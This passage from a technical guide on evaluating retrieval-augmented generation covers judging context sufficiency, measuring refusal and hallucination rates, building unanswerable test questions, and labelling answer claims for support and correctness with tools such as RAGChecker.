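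For stale documents, the record also needs a date. The correct answer to "How tall is the tower?" was 324 metres before a new antenna went up in 2022 and 330 metres afterwards. The evaluator has to decide whether the reference answer should be correct for when the documents were frozen or for when the user asks. Thakur and colleagues chose the user's time. One of their questions is about copper horse armour, which the wiki documented only after the freeze. Its absence from the frozen documents doesn't show that the item does not exist. Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 armour points, but the later wiki gives 4.

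When documents contradict each other, each version of the answer has some support. The evaluator needs a rule set in advance, such as that the newest official document takes precedence. If no rule settles a question, it is better to report that question separately than to count whichever answer the system gave as correct.

The reference answer may also be wrong. Joren and colleagues found cases where a model had enough information, answered, and was marked wrong because the reference answer disagreed with the source. Evaluators should therefore recheck every answer that is supported but marked wrong. If two of the eight such answers in the example were right, the share of wrong answers would fall from 16.7 to 14.4 percent, while the unsupported rate would stay at 17.8 percent. Evaluators should then apply the corrected reference answers to every system in the comparison, because correcting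 only the cases that one system's developers complain about would favour that system.

### Deciding whether the retrieved context is enough

A person can fill in the coverage record for a few hundred questions, but the retrieved context changes whenever the retriever does. *Sufficient Context*, the 2024 study by Joren and colleagues, offers a way to label it automatically. For a question Q and a context C, the definition is:

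C is sufficient if and only if there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

The definition does not refer to a reference answer, so a passage saying that the tower opened in 1887 is sufficient even though the date is wrong. This makes the label usable in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer yet, but it measures only coverage, not document quality.

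Relevant passages are often insufficient to answer a question. Joren and colleagues give the question "What country does Ali live in?" and the context "Ali lives in Paris", which could mean Paris in France or Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory or inconclusive passages count as insufficient unless they also show which answer applies. A context can combine facts from several passages, but the reader is not allowed to fill in a missing link. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to determine where Bob was born.

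To test whether a model could apply the definition, they labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They made the set difficult by including contexts that mention the right names without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label in 93 percent of cases. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the context agreed with it in 81 percent.

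Eight errors in 115 is a good result, but on so small a sample the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 96 percent. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) later reported a harder test, using pairs that differ in sufficiency but otherwise have much in common, for instance because one necessary passage was replaced with a related one. A newer frontier model, asked to judge sufficiency in the same way, ranked the sufficient side higher in 78.4 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. This figure is not directly comparable to accuracy, but it suggests that an evaluator should check the automatic labels on a sample of their own data, especially if the retriever tends to return passages that are related but insufficient.

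Joren and colleagues then used their rater on three public question sets. It labelled 77.4 percent of contexts as sufficient for FreshQA, which pairs questions whose answers change over time with hand-picked web pages. The figure was about 44 percent for HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. An evaluator who assumed that the passages in those two sets always contained the answer would blame the model for many of the retriever's failures.

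In this setting, the leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Errors by the rater explain little of that. On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, about 4 of the 53 contexts it called insufficient were actually sufficient, which would add only a few percentage points. The choice of questions matters much more. On the hand-labelled set, where Joren and colleagues chose questions that depend on the context, five models answered correctly in 8 to 23 percent of the insufficient cases, declined in 50 to 73 percent and answered wrongly in 15 to 40 percent. The models could probably answer more of the public questions from memory, since GPT-4o got 48 percent of the HotpotQA questions right with no documents.

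So a correct answer is poor evidence that the documents contained it, especially when the subject is well known. An evaluator using private company documents should expect fewer correct answers from the model's memory than one asking about films and footballers.

Models also failed on some questions where the context was sufficient, and better retrieval would not fix those failures. On the hand-labelled set, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 82 to 86 percent of the questions with sufficient context. Gemini gave wrong answers to 14 percent of these questions and GPT-4o to 13 percent. Claude gave wrong answers to 3 percent, and its failures were mostly refusals.

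### Whether retrieved passages make models decline less

In the study's best-known result, described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined far fewer questions once they had passages. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell only slightly, from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident and so more likely to hallucinate.

The refusal rates cover all questions, including those that the passages answer, so some of the fall is the intended effect of retrieval. Gemini declined every FreshQA question when it had no documents, which is reasonable for questions about current facts, and most FreshQA contexts were sufficient. To show that passages harm a model's judgement, one would have to compare refusal rates only on questions the model should decline.

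The study also used old model versions, from May to August 2024, and later tests have not consistently found the same effect. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations (some ran with reasoning both on and off), using only unanswerable questions. A single retrieval of five passages significantly raised the share of questions that models correctly declined to answer in 38 of the 40 configurations. The passages seem to have helped the models detect that information was missing.

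More retrieval undid part of this gain. When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, correct refusals fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, compared with a single round. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, at 69.3 percent against 68.5. Giving models ten passages instead of five also reduced correct refusals. This fits Joren and colleagues' explanation better, since more related text may look like an answer.

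*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, also reports a rise in refusals. With five retrieved passages, the share of questions the model declined rose from 22.6 to 74.9 percent for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0 to 49.8 percent for Qwen3.8. When the retriever missed the relevant document, the models treated the information as unavailable and stopped trying to answer from memory, which pulled their overall scores below those without retrieval. In a system that must answer only from its documents, the same refusals would be correct.

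*The RAT* (2026) separates cases where retrieval succeeded from cases where it failed, and finds that models declined to answer much more often after a failure. The size of this increase varied between models, even when their overall accuracy was similar.

The other half of the 2024 finding, that models often answer when they should decline, has held up better, at least for small open models. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0 to 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient context, and some also refused up to 29.7 percent of the questions they could have answered. It is therefore safest to measure how retrieval affects refusals in each system, keeping the sufficient and insufficient cases separate.

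### What Vectara's leaderboard measures

Many published hallucination rates come from tests that have no knowledge base. The best-known example is the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Each model must summarize articles using only the information in them. A classifier called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinated. Refusals affect a separate figure, the answer rate.

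The version Vectara introduced in late 2025 uses a private set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent. So a model that reasons better does not necessarily follow a text more faithfully.

The reference in this test is the article, which stands in for the retrieved context. This isolates one component of a RAG system, the model's ability to keep to a given text, and allows a fair comparison of many models on the same material. But the test has no retriever, so the rate does not measure how often a system would find the right document. The articles' accuracy is also not checked. If an article says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, a summary that repeats the error passes, and one that corrects it to 1889 should fail.

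True additions are common enough to affect the results. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used 750 summaries in which people had marked the hallucinations. The labels included "unwanted" for contradictory or unsupported content and "benign" for content that is missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. Unwanted hallucinations appeared in 53 percent of the summaries, and the figure rises to 73 percent if benign and questionable ones are counted too. These rates are unusually high because the articles were ones on which automatic detectors often disagreed. The ranking of the ten models also changed with the type of hallucination counted.

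Each summary is scored as a whole, so one small error counts as much as ten serious ones, and a longer summary has more room for an error. Copying sentences from the article is a safe strategy, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. Vectara's newer prompt limits this by capping the summary at 20 percent of the article's length.

Tamber and colleagues also run a second leaderboard, which includes question answering and uses a language model, guided by human-labelled examples, as the judge. It counts invalid responses, such as those that fail to provide a meaningful summary, as hallucinations, whereas Vectara's original leaderboard leaves refusals out. Counting the ten declined questions in the 100-question run as invalid responses would raise the unsupported rate from 17.8 to 26 percent without any change in the answers.

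## Writing questions the knowledge base cannot answer

To measure how often a system answers when it should decline, an evaluator needs questions whose answers are not in the documents. Existing question sets contain few of them. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, for example, only 18 of 1,000 questions had no answer in the collection. Evaluators therefore usually write such questions themselves or have a language model write them. They need to make sure that the answer is missing and avoid clues that would let a system decline without reading the documents.

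### Four reasons for having no answer

A question is unanswerable for a given knowledge base if nothing in that knowledge base settles it. There are four common reasons, and they call for different responses:

| Reason | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | How many people visited the Eiffel Tower in 1905? (The documents give no figure.) | Decline, and explain that the documents do not cover it |
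| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Correct the premise |
| Underspecified question | What is the capital of Georgia? | Ask whether the user means the country or the US state, or answer for both |
| Fact nobody knows | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Explain that there is no answer yet |

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, use the last three examples in their test set, OverSearchQA.

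A question about a missing fact is unanswerable only for a particular collection. If someone adds a document with the 1905 visitor figure, the question becomes answerable and its label has to change. A question that assumes tigers lay eggs has a false premise whatever the collection contains, but a document that describes tiger cubs would support the correction. Without such a document, the model has to correct the premise from memory, so the evaluator of a documents-only system should decide in advance whether to allow that.

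Whether a question is underspecified can also depend on the collection. "What time is breakfast?" is clear if the documents are one hotel's handbook, but not if they cover a whole chain. Questions about facts that nobody knows today need a date, because the answers may be in the news next year.

### Three ways to remove the answer

| Method | Main cost | Shortcut for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the supporting documents | Finding every other passage that gives the fact | Answer from memory, or notice that fewer passages came back |
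| Ask about facts newer than the collection | Replacing the questions as models and documents catch up | Decline anything with a recent date |
| Alter an answerable question | Careful writing and checking | Notice odd wording or a mismatch with the passage |

An advantage of deletion is that the question stays the same. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran each question on an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then again with every passage from the supporting articles filtered out, about 30 per question. Facts often appear in several articles, so they kept a question only if none of the top 50 remaining passages contained the answer. Only 257 questions from Natural Questions met this and their other conditions.

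Deleting the supporting articles from the knowledge base does not remove the answer from the model's memory. Without those articles, Claude Opus 5.5 still answered about 41 percent of the questions correctly and declined no more than 2 percent. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, answered about 4 percent correctly. Across the models tested, 65 percent of the hallucinated answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, so not all wrong answers came from memory.

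A refusal filter can also use the number of passages as a clue. In one dataset that Chen and colleagues used for pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence, the number of passages alone identified the set with sufficient evidence 89 percent of the time. Chandradevan and colleagues avoided this by always returning the same number of passages.

Replacing the deleted passage with a related one also keeps the number of passages constant, but it can leave a different clue. In pairs that Chen and colleagues built this way, the replacement usually shared fewer important words with the question, and this difference alone identified the sufficient side 94 percent of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both sides cut that to 51 percent, about chance. But a classifier that read the passages without the question still reached 74 percent. An off-the-shelf system is unlikely to have learned such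 clues, but a filter trained on similar pairs may depend on them.

Questions about recent events rule out answers from memory only while the events are newer than the model's training data. Invented facts remain usable for longer. NeoQA, one of the datasets Chen and colleagues use, consists of fabricated news, so a model can't have learned the events from real reporting. To use this approach on their own collection, evaluators would have to add invented documents to it.

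The best-known altered questions are in SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know*. Crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that resemble answerable ones. A strong system of the time had an F1 of 86 percent on the original SQuAD and 66 percent on SQuAD 2.0. But *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that a later model, when given the passage, detected the unanswerable questions with almost 95 percent accuracy. Many of them contained made-up names or contradicted the passage, so they were easier to spot than questions from real users, which documents often answer in part.

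Unanswerable questions are even easier to detect when they are unrelated to the passage. In Chen and colleagues' tests on SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable from unrelated questions 99 percent of the time. The same method was right only 57 percent of the time when the unanswerable questions were ones crowdworkers had written about the passage. An altered question should therefore stay close to the documents and differ from the original as little as possible, for example by a single year.

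### UAEval4RAG

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, automate the writing. Their framework, UAEval4RAG, generates six categories of request for any knowledge base:

- Underspecified: "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?", with no country given.
- False presupposition: a request for the opening date of the first Disney resort in Georgia, where there isn't one.
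- Nonsensical: "How do I turn purple into time?"
- Modality-limited: asking a text-only system for a photo.
- Safety-concerned: how to disable the seatbelt warning in other people's cars.
- Out-of-database: a relevant question whose answer is not in the knowledge base.

For the first five categories, the framework picks a random chunk of the knowledge base. A language model receives the chunk, the category's definition and some examples, then writes a request and explains why it fits the category. A second prompt is used to check the result. For instance, "How many paintings are in the Louvre Museum?" should be rejected as an example of an underspecified request, because the museum's name probably identifies it well enough.

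Out-of-database requests have a separate pipeline:

1. A model extracts key phrases from the knowledge base.
2. The framework collects the latest news articles on those phrases.
3. A model writes a question and answer from each article.
4. The framework retrieves the six chunks of the knowledge base most similar to the question, and a model tries to answer from them.
5. A judge compares that answer with the one from the news article. If they do not match, the question counts as out-of-database.

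Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two knowledge bases and judged an average of 92 percent valid for each. They checked whether each request and its explanation fitted the category's definition, which does not require searching the whole collection. The 92 percent is therefore weak evidence that the answers were absent from the knowledge base.

The pipeline checks whether a question is unanswerable against only the six chunks it retrieves. An answerable question will wrongly pass this check if the answer is in a chunk that wasn't retrieved, or if the model misses the answer in one of the six.

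Suppose the documents answer 200 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the retriever finds the right passage for 91 percent of those, as the standard retriever did in Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test. Even if the model never overlooks an answer in a retrieved passage, 18 answerable questions remain among the 818 labelled unanswerable, or about 2 percent. If the documents answer 500 of the candidates, the share rises to 8 percent. These errors penalise good systems in particular, since a system with a better retriever may find the missed passage and answer correctly, which is then counted as a failure to decline.

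UAEval4RAG scores the responses to unanswerable requests with two main ratios:

acceptable ratio = responses that suit the category / all unanswerable requests

unanswered ratio = responses that decline / all unanswerable requests

A response that corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question is acceptable. For an out-of-database request, the system must decline or point out that the knowledge base lacks the information. The rules for underspecified requests are inconsistent. A plain refusal is acceptable under the written criteria, but "I don't know" is marked unacceptable in an example in the judge's instructions because the model should have asked for clarification. Evaluators who reuse the framework should resolve this inconsistency first.

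The two ratios can differ widely. On a knowledge base built for TriviaQA questions, one prompt gave an acceptable ratio of 84.3 percent and an unanswered ratio of 39.2 percent. A more restrictive prompt raised the unanswered ratio to 88.0 percent, but most of the extra refusals brought no benefit, since the acceptable ratio fell to 83.0 percent and correctness on answerable questions fell from 88.4 to 74.8 percent.

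Results also vary by category. On the same knowledge base, three models responded acceptably to 77 to 95 percent of out-of-database requests but only 17 to 34 percent of underspecified ones. An average over all six categories depends heavily on the share of requests in each. Evaluators who want to know whether a system stays within its documents should report the out-of-database result separately, since refusing an unsafe request or a request for a photo has little to do with staying within the documents.

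### Questions that take several steps

Even when a question involves several facts, a system may be able to answer it without connecting them. Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the passages contain only one birth date. A model can give that date without working out who directed the film. If an evaluator deletes the passage naming the director to make the question unanswerable, the model can still guess the right date.

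In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to prevent such shortcuts with questions they call CRUMQs. Their pipeline identifies the topics of a collection and gathers up to 200 recent articles on each from news sites and scientific archives. A model then writes questions from groups of two to six text chunks, at least one of which comes from outside the collection. A question is fully unanswerable if all its chunks come from outside the collection, and partly unanswerable if only some do.

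The pipeline then checks that the ten most relevant chunks in the collection do not answer the question. This check has the same weakness as UAEval4RAG's, which covers six chunks. A final filter discards questions that do not need the intended number of steps, or that score badly on criteria such as whether the answer is correct and unique. The pipeline produced 3,048 questions for two collections.

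To test for shortcuts, the researchers gave models the documents containing the answers and used a probe to estimate how much of each model's score did not depend on connecting the facts. That share was at most 23.6 percent for CRUMQs, compared with up to 96.7 percent for an earlier set, MultiHop-RAG. This is good evidence that CRUMQs require several connected facts, but the test does not show whether those facts are absent from the collection.

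In the main test, models could search only the original collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptable ratio was 23 percent on CRUMQs and 48 percent on UAEval4RAG's out-of-database questions. GPT-4o's was 24 percent and 67 percent, and GPT-5's was 28 percent on both. The models also correctly answered 12 to 19 percent of the CRUMQs and 26 to 39 percent of the UAEval4RAG questions, although the documents supposedly did not contain the answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' memory, but some of the answers may instead have been in chunks that the absence checks did not cover.

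*HopRefusalBench* varies the place where a chain of reasoning breaks. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), who built it, took single questions with a false premise, missing details or an unknown answer. They extended these along links between Wikipedia pages into questions of two to five steps. The flaw can come at the start, in the middle or at the end. Take the false premise that Gustave Eiffel won a Nobel Prize:

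- Start: Who was president of France in the year Gustave Eiffel won the Nobel Prize?
- Middle: Who was president of France in the year that the engineer whose company built the Eiffel Tower won the Nobel Prize?
- End: In what year did the engineer whose company built the Eiffel Tower win the Nobel Prize?

The benchmark has 889 questions. The researchers checked 89 of them by hand, and 80 met their core criteria. Ten models could search a copy of Wikipedia up to eight times per question. The researchers did not instruct the models to decline, and they counted a refusal as correct only if it identified the actual flaw.

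The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, refused correctly on 42.9 percent of the questions. Its rate was 55.4 percent when the flaw came at the end, but only about 30 percent when the flaw came earlier and still left a plausible question to pursue. All ten models did best on false premises, with 17.1 to 59.0 percent correct, and worst on underspecified questions, with 1.2 to 11.6 percent. Only 86 questions are underspecified, so small differences between models on them mean little.

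Searching often made the models worse at refusing flawed questions. Depending on the model, they no longer correctly refused 20.4 to 67.3 percent of the questions they had correctly refused without search, and they correctly refused only 4.2 to 16.9 percent of the rest. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7 percent of the questions as if they had no flaw, while Qwen3.6-27B ran out of searches on 54.8 percent. Because the questions themselves are all flawed, the benchmark does not test whether a system notices that a particular collection lacks a fact.

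### Looking for the answer's exact words

A simple way to find unanswerable questions is to search the retrieved passages for the reference answer. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) labels a question unanswerable if none of the top five passages contains the answer string. This marks 24 to 35 percent of the questions in four standard datasets as unanswerable. The label applies only to the retrieved passages, so the knowledge base may still contain the answer.

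The rule makes mistakes in both directions. Joren and colleagues compared a similar string check with their 115 human labels. The precision and recall they report imply these counts:

| | People judged the context sufficient | People judged it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Answer string present | 47 | 7 |
| Answer string absent | 15 | 46 |

The rule would label 61 contexts insufficient, but 15 of them (about a quarter) were sufficient. It would label 54 sufficient, but 7 of them were insufficient. Joren and colleagues chose difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary data may be lower.

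The string may be missing because the passages word the answer differently, such as "fourteen" for "14", or because the reference answer is wrong. In one of Park and Lee's examples, the question asks for the largest city in Ohio and the reference answer is Cleveland, but the largest city is Columbus. If the passages state this and never mention Cleveland, the rule labels the question unanswerable and counts a correct answer as a hallucination.

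The rule also hides errors taken from the documents. If the only relevant passage gives 1887 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year, the correct string "1889" is absent, so under the rule, the system should decline to answer.

The opposite error can occur when the right string appears for an unrelated reason. A passage about the Eiffel Tower's ironwork might mention an exhibition held in 1889 without giving the tower's opening date. The rule would treat the question as answerable and count a sensible refusal as a failure. This is especially likely with short answers such as years and small numbers.

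*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) uses a better check. GPT-4o receives one document and must give an answer that means the same as the reference answer. In a collection of fictional documents, 959 of 7,500 questions failed this check even when GPT-4o was given the document they came from. With real facts, the model might answer from memory, so an evaluator should also require it to quote the supporting sentence.

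### A procedure for building the test set

1. Pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one. If the documents give the number of visitors in 1900 but not in 1905, ask about both years. OverSearchQA balances its 1,188 questions by length and similarity of meaning, but one example sets the winner of the 2030 World Cup against the location of the last one. The future date is enough to tell them apart, so it is worth matching dates too. Count a pair as passed only if the system answers the answerable question correctly and responds properly to the other. A system that always answers or always declines then scores zero.

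2. Search the whole collection for the answer, by keyword as well as by vector, and read well beyond the top ten results. For a small collection, a model can check every document on the subject. If a tested system later cites a passage that does answer the question, correct the label and rescore every system.

3. Have people check a random sample of the questions. They should search the documents themselves instead of only reading the question and a model's explanation. They should also confirm the reason it has no answer, because that determines the right response. If they find no errors in 100 questions, up to about 3 percent of the full set could still be faulty.

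4. Ask each model the same questions several times without documents, and record whether it knows the answers. Keep the questions it can answer, since they can reveal parametric leakage. If a model gets a question right with retrieval but never without it, search the collection again, because the answer may be there after all.

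## Labelling each claim for support and for correctness

After the system answers the test questions, the evaluator splits each answer into claims and labels each one. *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source tool that does this with a language model.

### Labelling a ten-claim answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader can check one at a time.
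2. Compare each claim with the reference answer. RAGChecker counts a claim as correct if it follows from the reference answer and as incorrect otherwise.
3. Compare each claim with every retrieved passage and record which passages support it.
4. Put the claim in one of four cells: correct and supported, correct but unsupported, grounded error, or unsupported error.

Without step 2, grounded errors would go undetected. The detector in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) checks only support, and the paper recommends showing reviewers the passage so that they can judge the source too.

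Suppose a user asks who built the Eiffel Tower, where, when and why, and how tall it is. The reference answer makes six claims: Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, it stands in Paris, its purpose was the 1889 World's Fair, work began in January 1887, it opened in May 1889, and it is 330 metres tall. The system retrieves four passages:

- History page: "In January 1887, Gustave Eiffel's company began building the wrought-iron tower in Paris. The foundations took five months."
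- Leaflet: "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, which opened in 1887."
- 2019 guide: "The tower is 324 metres tall and has three levels for visitors."
- 2023 web page: "A new antenna has raised the tower to 330 metres."

The system's answer makes ten claims:

| Claim | In the reference answer? | Supporting passages | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower | yes | History page, leaflet | Correct and supported |
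| 2. It stands in Paris | yes | History page | Correct and supported |
| 3. Work began in January 1887 | yes | History page | Correct and supported |
| 4. Its purpose was the 1889 World's Fair | yes | none | Correct but unsupported |
| 5. It opened in 1887 | no | Leaflet | Grounded error |
| 6. It is 324 metres tall | no | 2019 guide | Grounded error |
| 7. It is made of wrought iron | no | History page | Grounded error |
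| 8. It has three levels for visitors | no | 2019 guide | Grounded error |
| 9. Building it took five months | no | none | Unsupported error |
| 10. It was the world's tallest structure until 1950 | no | none | Unsupported error |

Claims 7 and 8 are true. They count as errors only because the reference answer does not mention the iron or the levels. The main weakness of this method is that it marks true claims as errors when the reference answer omits them.

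### RAGChecker's formulas

RAGChecker turns the labels into six measures of how the model used its passages. "Incorrect" means that a claim does not follow from the reference answer:

faithfulness = claims that a passage supports / all claims in the answer

relevant noise sensitivity = incorrect claims that a relevant passage supports / all claims in the answer

irrelevant noise sensitivity = incorrect claims that an irrelevant passage supports / all claims in the answer

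hallucination = incorrect claims that no passage supports / all claims in the answer

self-knowledge = correct claims that no passage supports / all claims in the answer

context utilization = reference claims found in both the passages and the answer / reference claims found in the passages

A passage is relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer. The 2019 guide is about the tower, but it is irrelevant by this rule because the height it gives is out of date and the reference answer does not mention the levels.

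| RAGChecker's name | Equivalent | Claims in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Supported claims | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7/10 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Grounded errors from relevant passages | 5, 7 | 2/10 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Grounded errors from irrelevant passages | 6, 8 | 2/10 |
| Hallucination | Unsupported errors | 9, 10 | 2/10 |
| Self-knowledge | Correct but unsupported claims | 4 | 1/10 |
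| Context utilization | Use of the reference claims that retrieval found | 1, 2, 3 | 3/4 |

Context utilization has a different denominator because it measures omissions. The passages contain four of the six reference claims: the builder, the city, the starting date and the height of 330 metres. The answer includes all but the height.

RAGChecker's "hallucination" rate covers only unsupported errors. In the example it is 20 percent, although 60 percent of the claims count as incorrect, because it leaves out the wrong opening year and the outdated height. Adding the two noise sensitivities gives the rate of grounded errors. Taken literally, the formulas would count a claim twice if a relevant and an irrelevant passage both supported it. The published averages seem to count such a claim once, since the share of correct claims, the two noise sensitivities and the hallucination rate add up to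 about 100 percent.

### What happened with a better retriever

Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains, including medicine, finance, novels and AI research. The systems paired two retrievers, the keyword-based BM25 and the vector-based E5-Mistral, with four language models. Each model received 20 passages of 300 tokens. A separate copy of Llama3-70B, one of the four models, split the answers into claims and checked them.

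With BM25 and GPT-4, an average of 39.0 percent of the claims in an answer did not follow from the reference answer and were counted as errors. Claims supported by relevant passages made up 26.2 percentage points of this, and claims supported only by irrelevant passages made up another 4.1, so grounded errors totaled 30.3 points. The remaining 8.7 points were unsupported errors, which means about 78 percent of the counted errors were grounded.

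The published averages also allow a comparison of all four cells for the two retrievers, each with GPT-4:

| Share of claims | BM25 | E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| Correct but unsupported | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Grounded error | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| Unsupported error | 8.7% | 5.7% |

E5-Mistral's passages contained 83.5 percent of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 74.0 percent for BM25. Switching from BM25 to E5-Mistral cut unsupported errors by about a third but raised grounded errors by 2.1 points, so the total fell by only about one point. A team that tracked only RAGChecker's hallucination rate would greatly overestimate the improvement.

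In the other three models, unsupported errors also fell, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, and grounded errors rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Ru and colleagues suggest that models tend to rely on all of a relevant passage, including the parts that do not help answer the question.

Changes to the settings had similar effects. In a smaller test, raising the number of passages from 5 to 20 increased faithfulness from 88.1 to 92.2 percent and combined noise sensitivity from 34.0 to 35.4 percent. Prompting the models to stay faithful to the documents and use as much relevant information as possible raised faithfulness further, to 93.6 percent, and noise sensitivity to 38.1 percent.

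These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to how a current system will perform. The same breakdown can be used for any system.

### True claims that the reference answer leaves out

The 30.3 percent is probably well above the true rate of grounded errors. In most of the ten domains, Ru and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short human answers into full sentences, using only the passages that annotators had selected. The expanded answers are easier to compare with a long response but still omit many true facts that a response might include.

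The results by domain fit this explanation. With BM25, GPT-4 made about 4 claims per answer on questions about novels, and 23.0 percent of them counted as grounded errors. On questions about AI research, it made about 18 claims per answer, and 51.2 percent counted as grounded errors. A question about a novel often has one narrow answer, whereas a question about earlier research methods can have many good ones, and a single reference answer won't list them all. Research questions may also lead to more real errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from incomplete reference answers.

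Ru and colleagues' human check does not settle this. Annotators compared 280 pairs of answers, and their overall preferences had a correlation of 0.62 with RAGChecker's scores, not far below the 0.70 between two annotators. But the annotators also saw GPT-4's critiques comparing each answer with the reference answer, so gaps in the reference could have influenced their preferences too.

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives stronger evidence. It applied RAGChecker to questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The knowledge base was the regulation itself, so a claim that follows from it should nearly always state the law correctly, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Yet with BM25 and GPT-5, RAGChecker counted 48.9 percent of the claims as grounded errors and only 1.5 percent as unsupported errors.

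Das and colleagues conclude that models tend to misinterpret or overgeneralize relevant passages. But a misinterpretation does not follow from the passage, so a reliable checker would have labelled it unsupported. Most of these claims were more likely correct points of law that the reference answer left out.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by recording three results in step 2 instead of two: the reference answer agrees with the claim, conflicts with it, or does not mention it. In the ten-claim example, the reference answer agrees with four claims and conflicts with three (the opening in 1887, the height of 324 metres and the five months of building). It does not mention the iron, the three levels or the record for height, so the evaluator has to look these up in a trusted source.

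The claims about the iron and the levels are true. The claim about the record is false, because the Chrysler Building overtook the tower in 1930. After this check, incorrect claims fall from six to four and grounded errors from four to two, while unsupported errors stay at two.

If there are too many unmentioned claims to look up, the evaluator can check a random sample and report how many were true. Without such a check, "not in the reference answer" is a more accurate label than "wrong". RAGChecker treats conflicting and unmentioned claims alike, which Ru and colleagues list as a limitation.

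### Splitting an answer without changing it

The labels can also go wrong before any comparison, when the answer is split into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set three requirements:

- Every claim must follow from the answer.
- Together, the claims must cover everything in the answer that a reader could check.
- Each claim must keep enough context that leaving out the rest does not change the verdict.

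The Claimify paper compared four methods of splitting answers into claims, using 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Depending on the method, 89.1 to 99.2 percent of the claims followed from the answer. VeriScore had the highest figure but captured only 56.1 percent of the checkable details, so it could easily have left out errors. For Claimify, the paper's own method, 99.0 percent of the claims followed from the answer, and it captured 87.6 percent of the details.

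Das and colleagues report that 98 to 99 percent of the claims extracted from legal answers were valid, although their totals for the dataset, 838 valid claims out of 968, give 87 percent. These figures also don't measure how many claims the tool missed.

Missing context can make a correct claim look false. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence says that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might mark it false because Smith opposes regulation in healthcare. The first version of *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) made a similar mistake when it reported that a hazard ratio of 1.38 in an answer contradicted the 1.37 in the cited table. The table gave both figures, for two different definitions of the medical outcome, and the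 answer had reported both correctly.

Splitting also has no natural limit. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". Such trivial claims are nearly always correct, so they lower the error rate without any change in the answer. If the ten-claim answer yielded ten more of them, its rate of unsupported errors would drop from 20 to 10 percent. The hand check of 30 examples in *WiCE* (2023), a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, found over-splitting in 13.3 percent.

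Splitting too little, by contrast, can lead a checker to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found. For example, it might accept "the tower stands in Paris and opened in 1890" because a passage mentions Paris.

The number of claims therefore depends heavily on the splitter. On the Copilot answers, Metropolitansky and Larson checked 27,717 claims from one method and 7,420 from another. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that a claim-based score can change with the splitting method even when the text stays the same. A fair comparison requires the same splitter, version and settings for every system.

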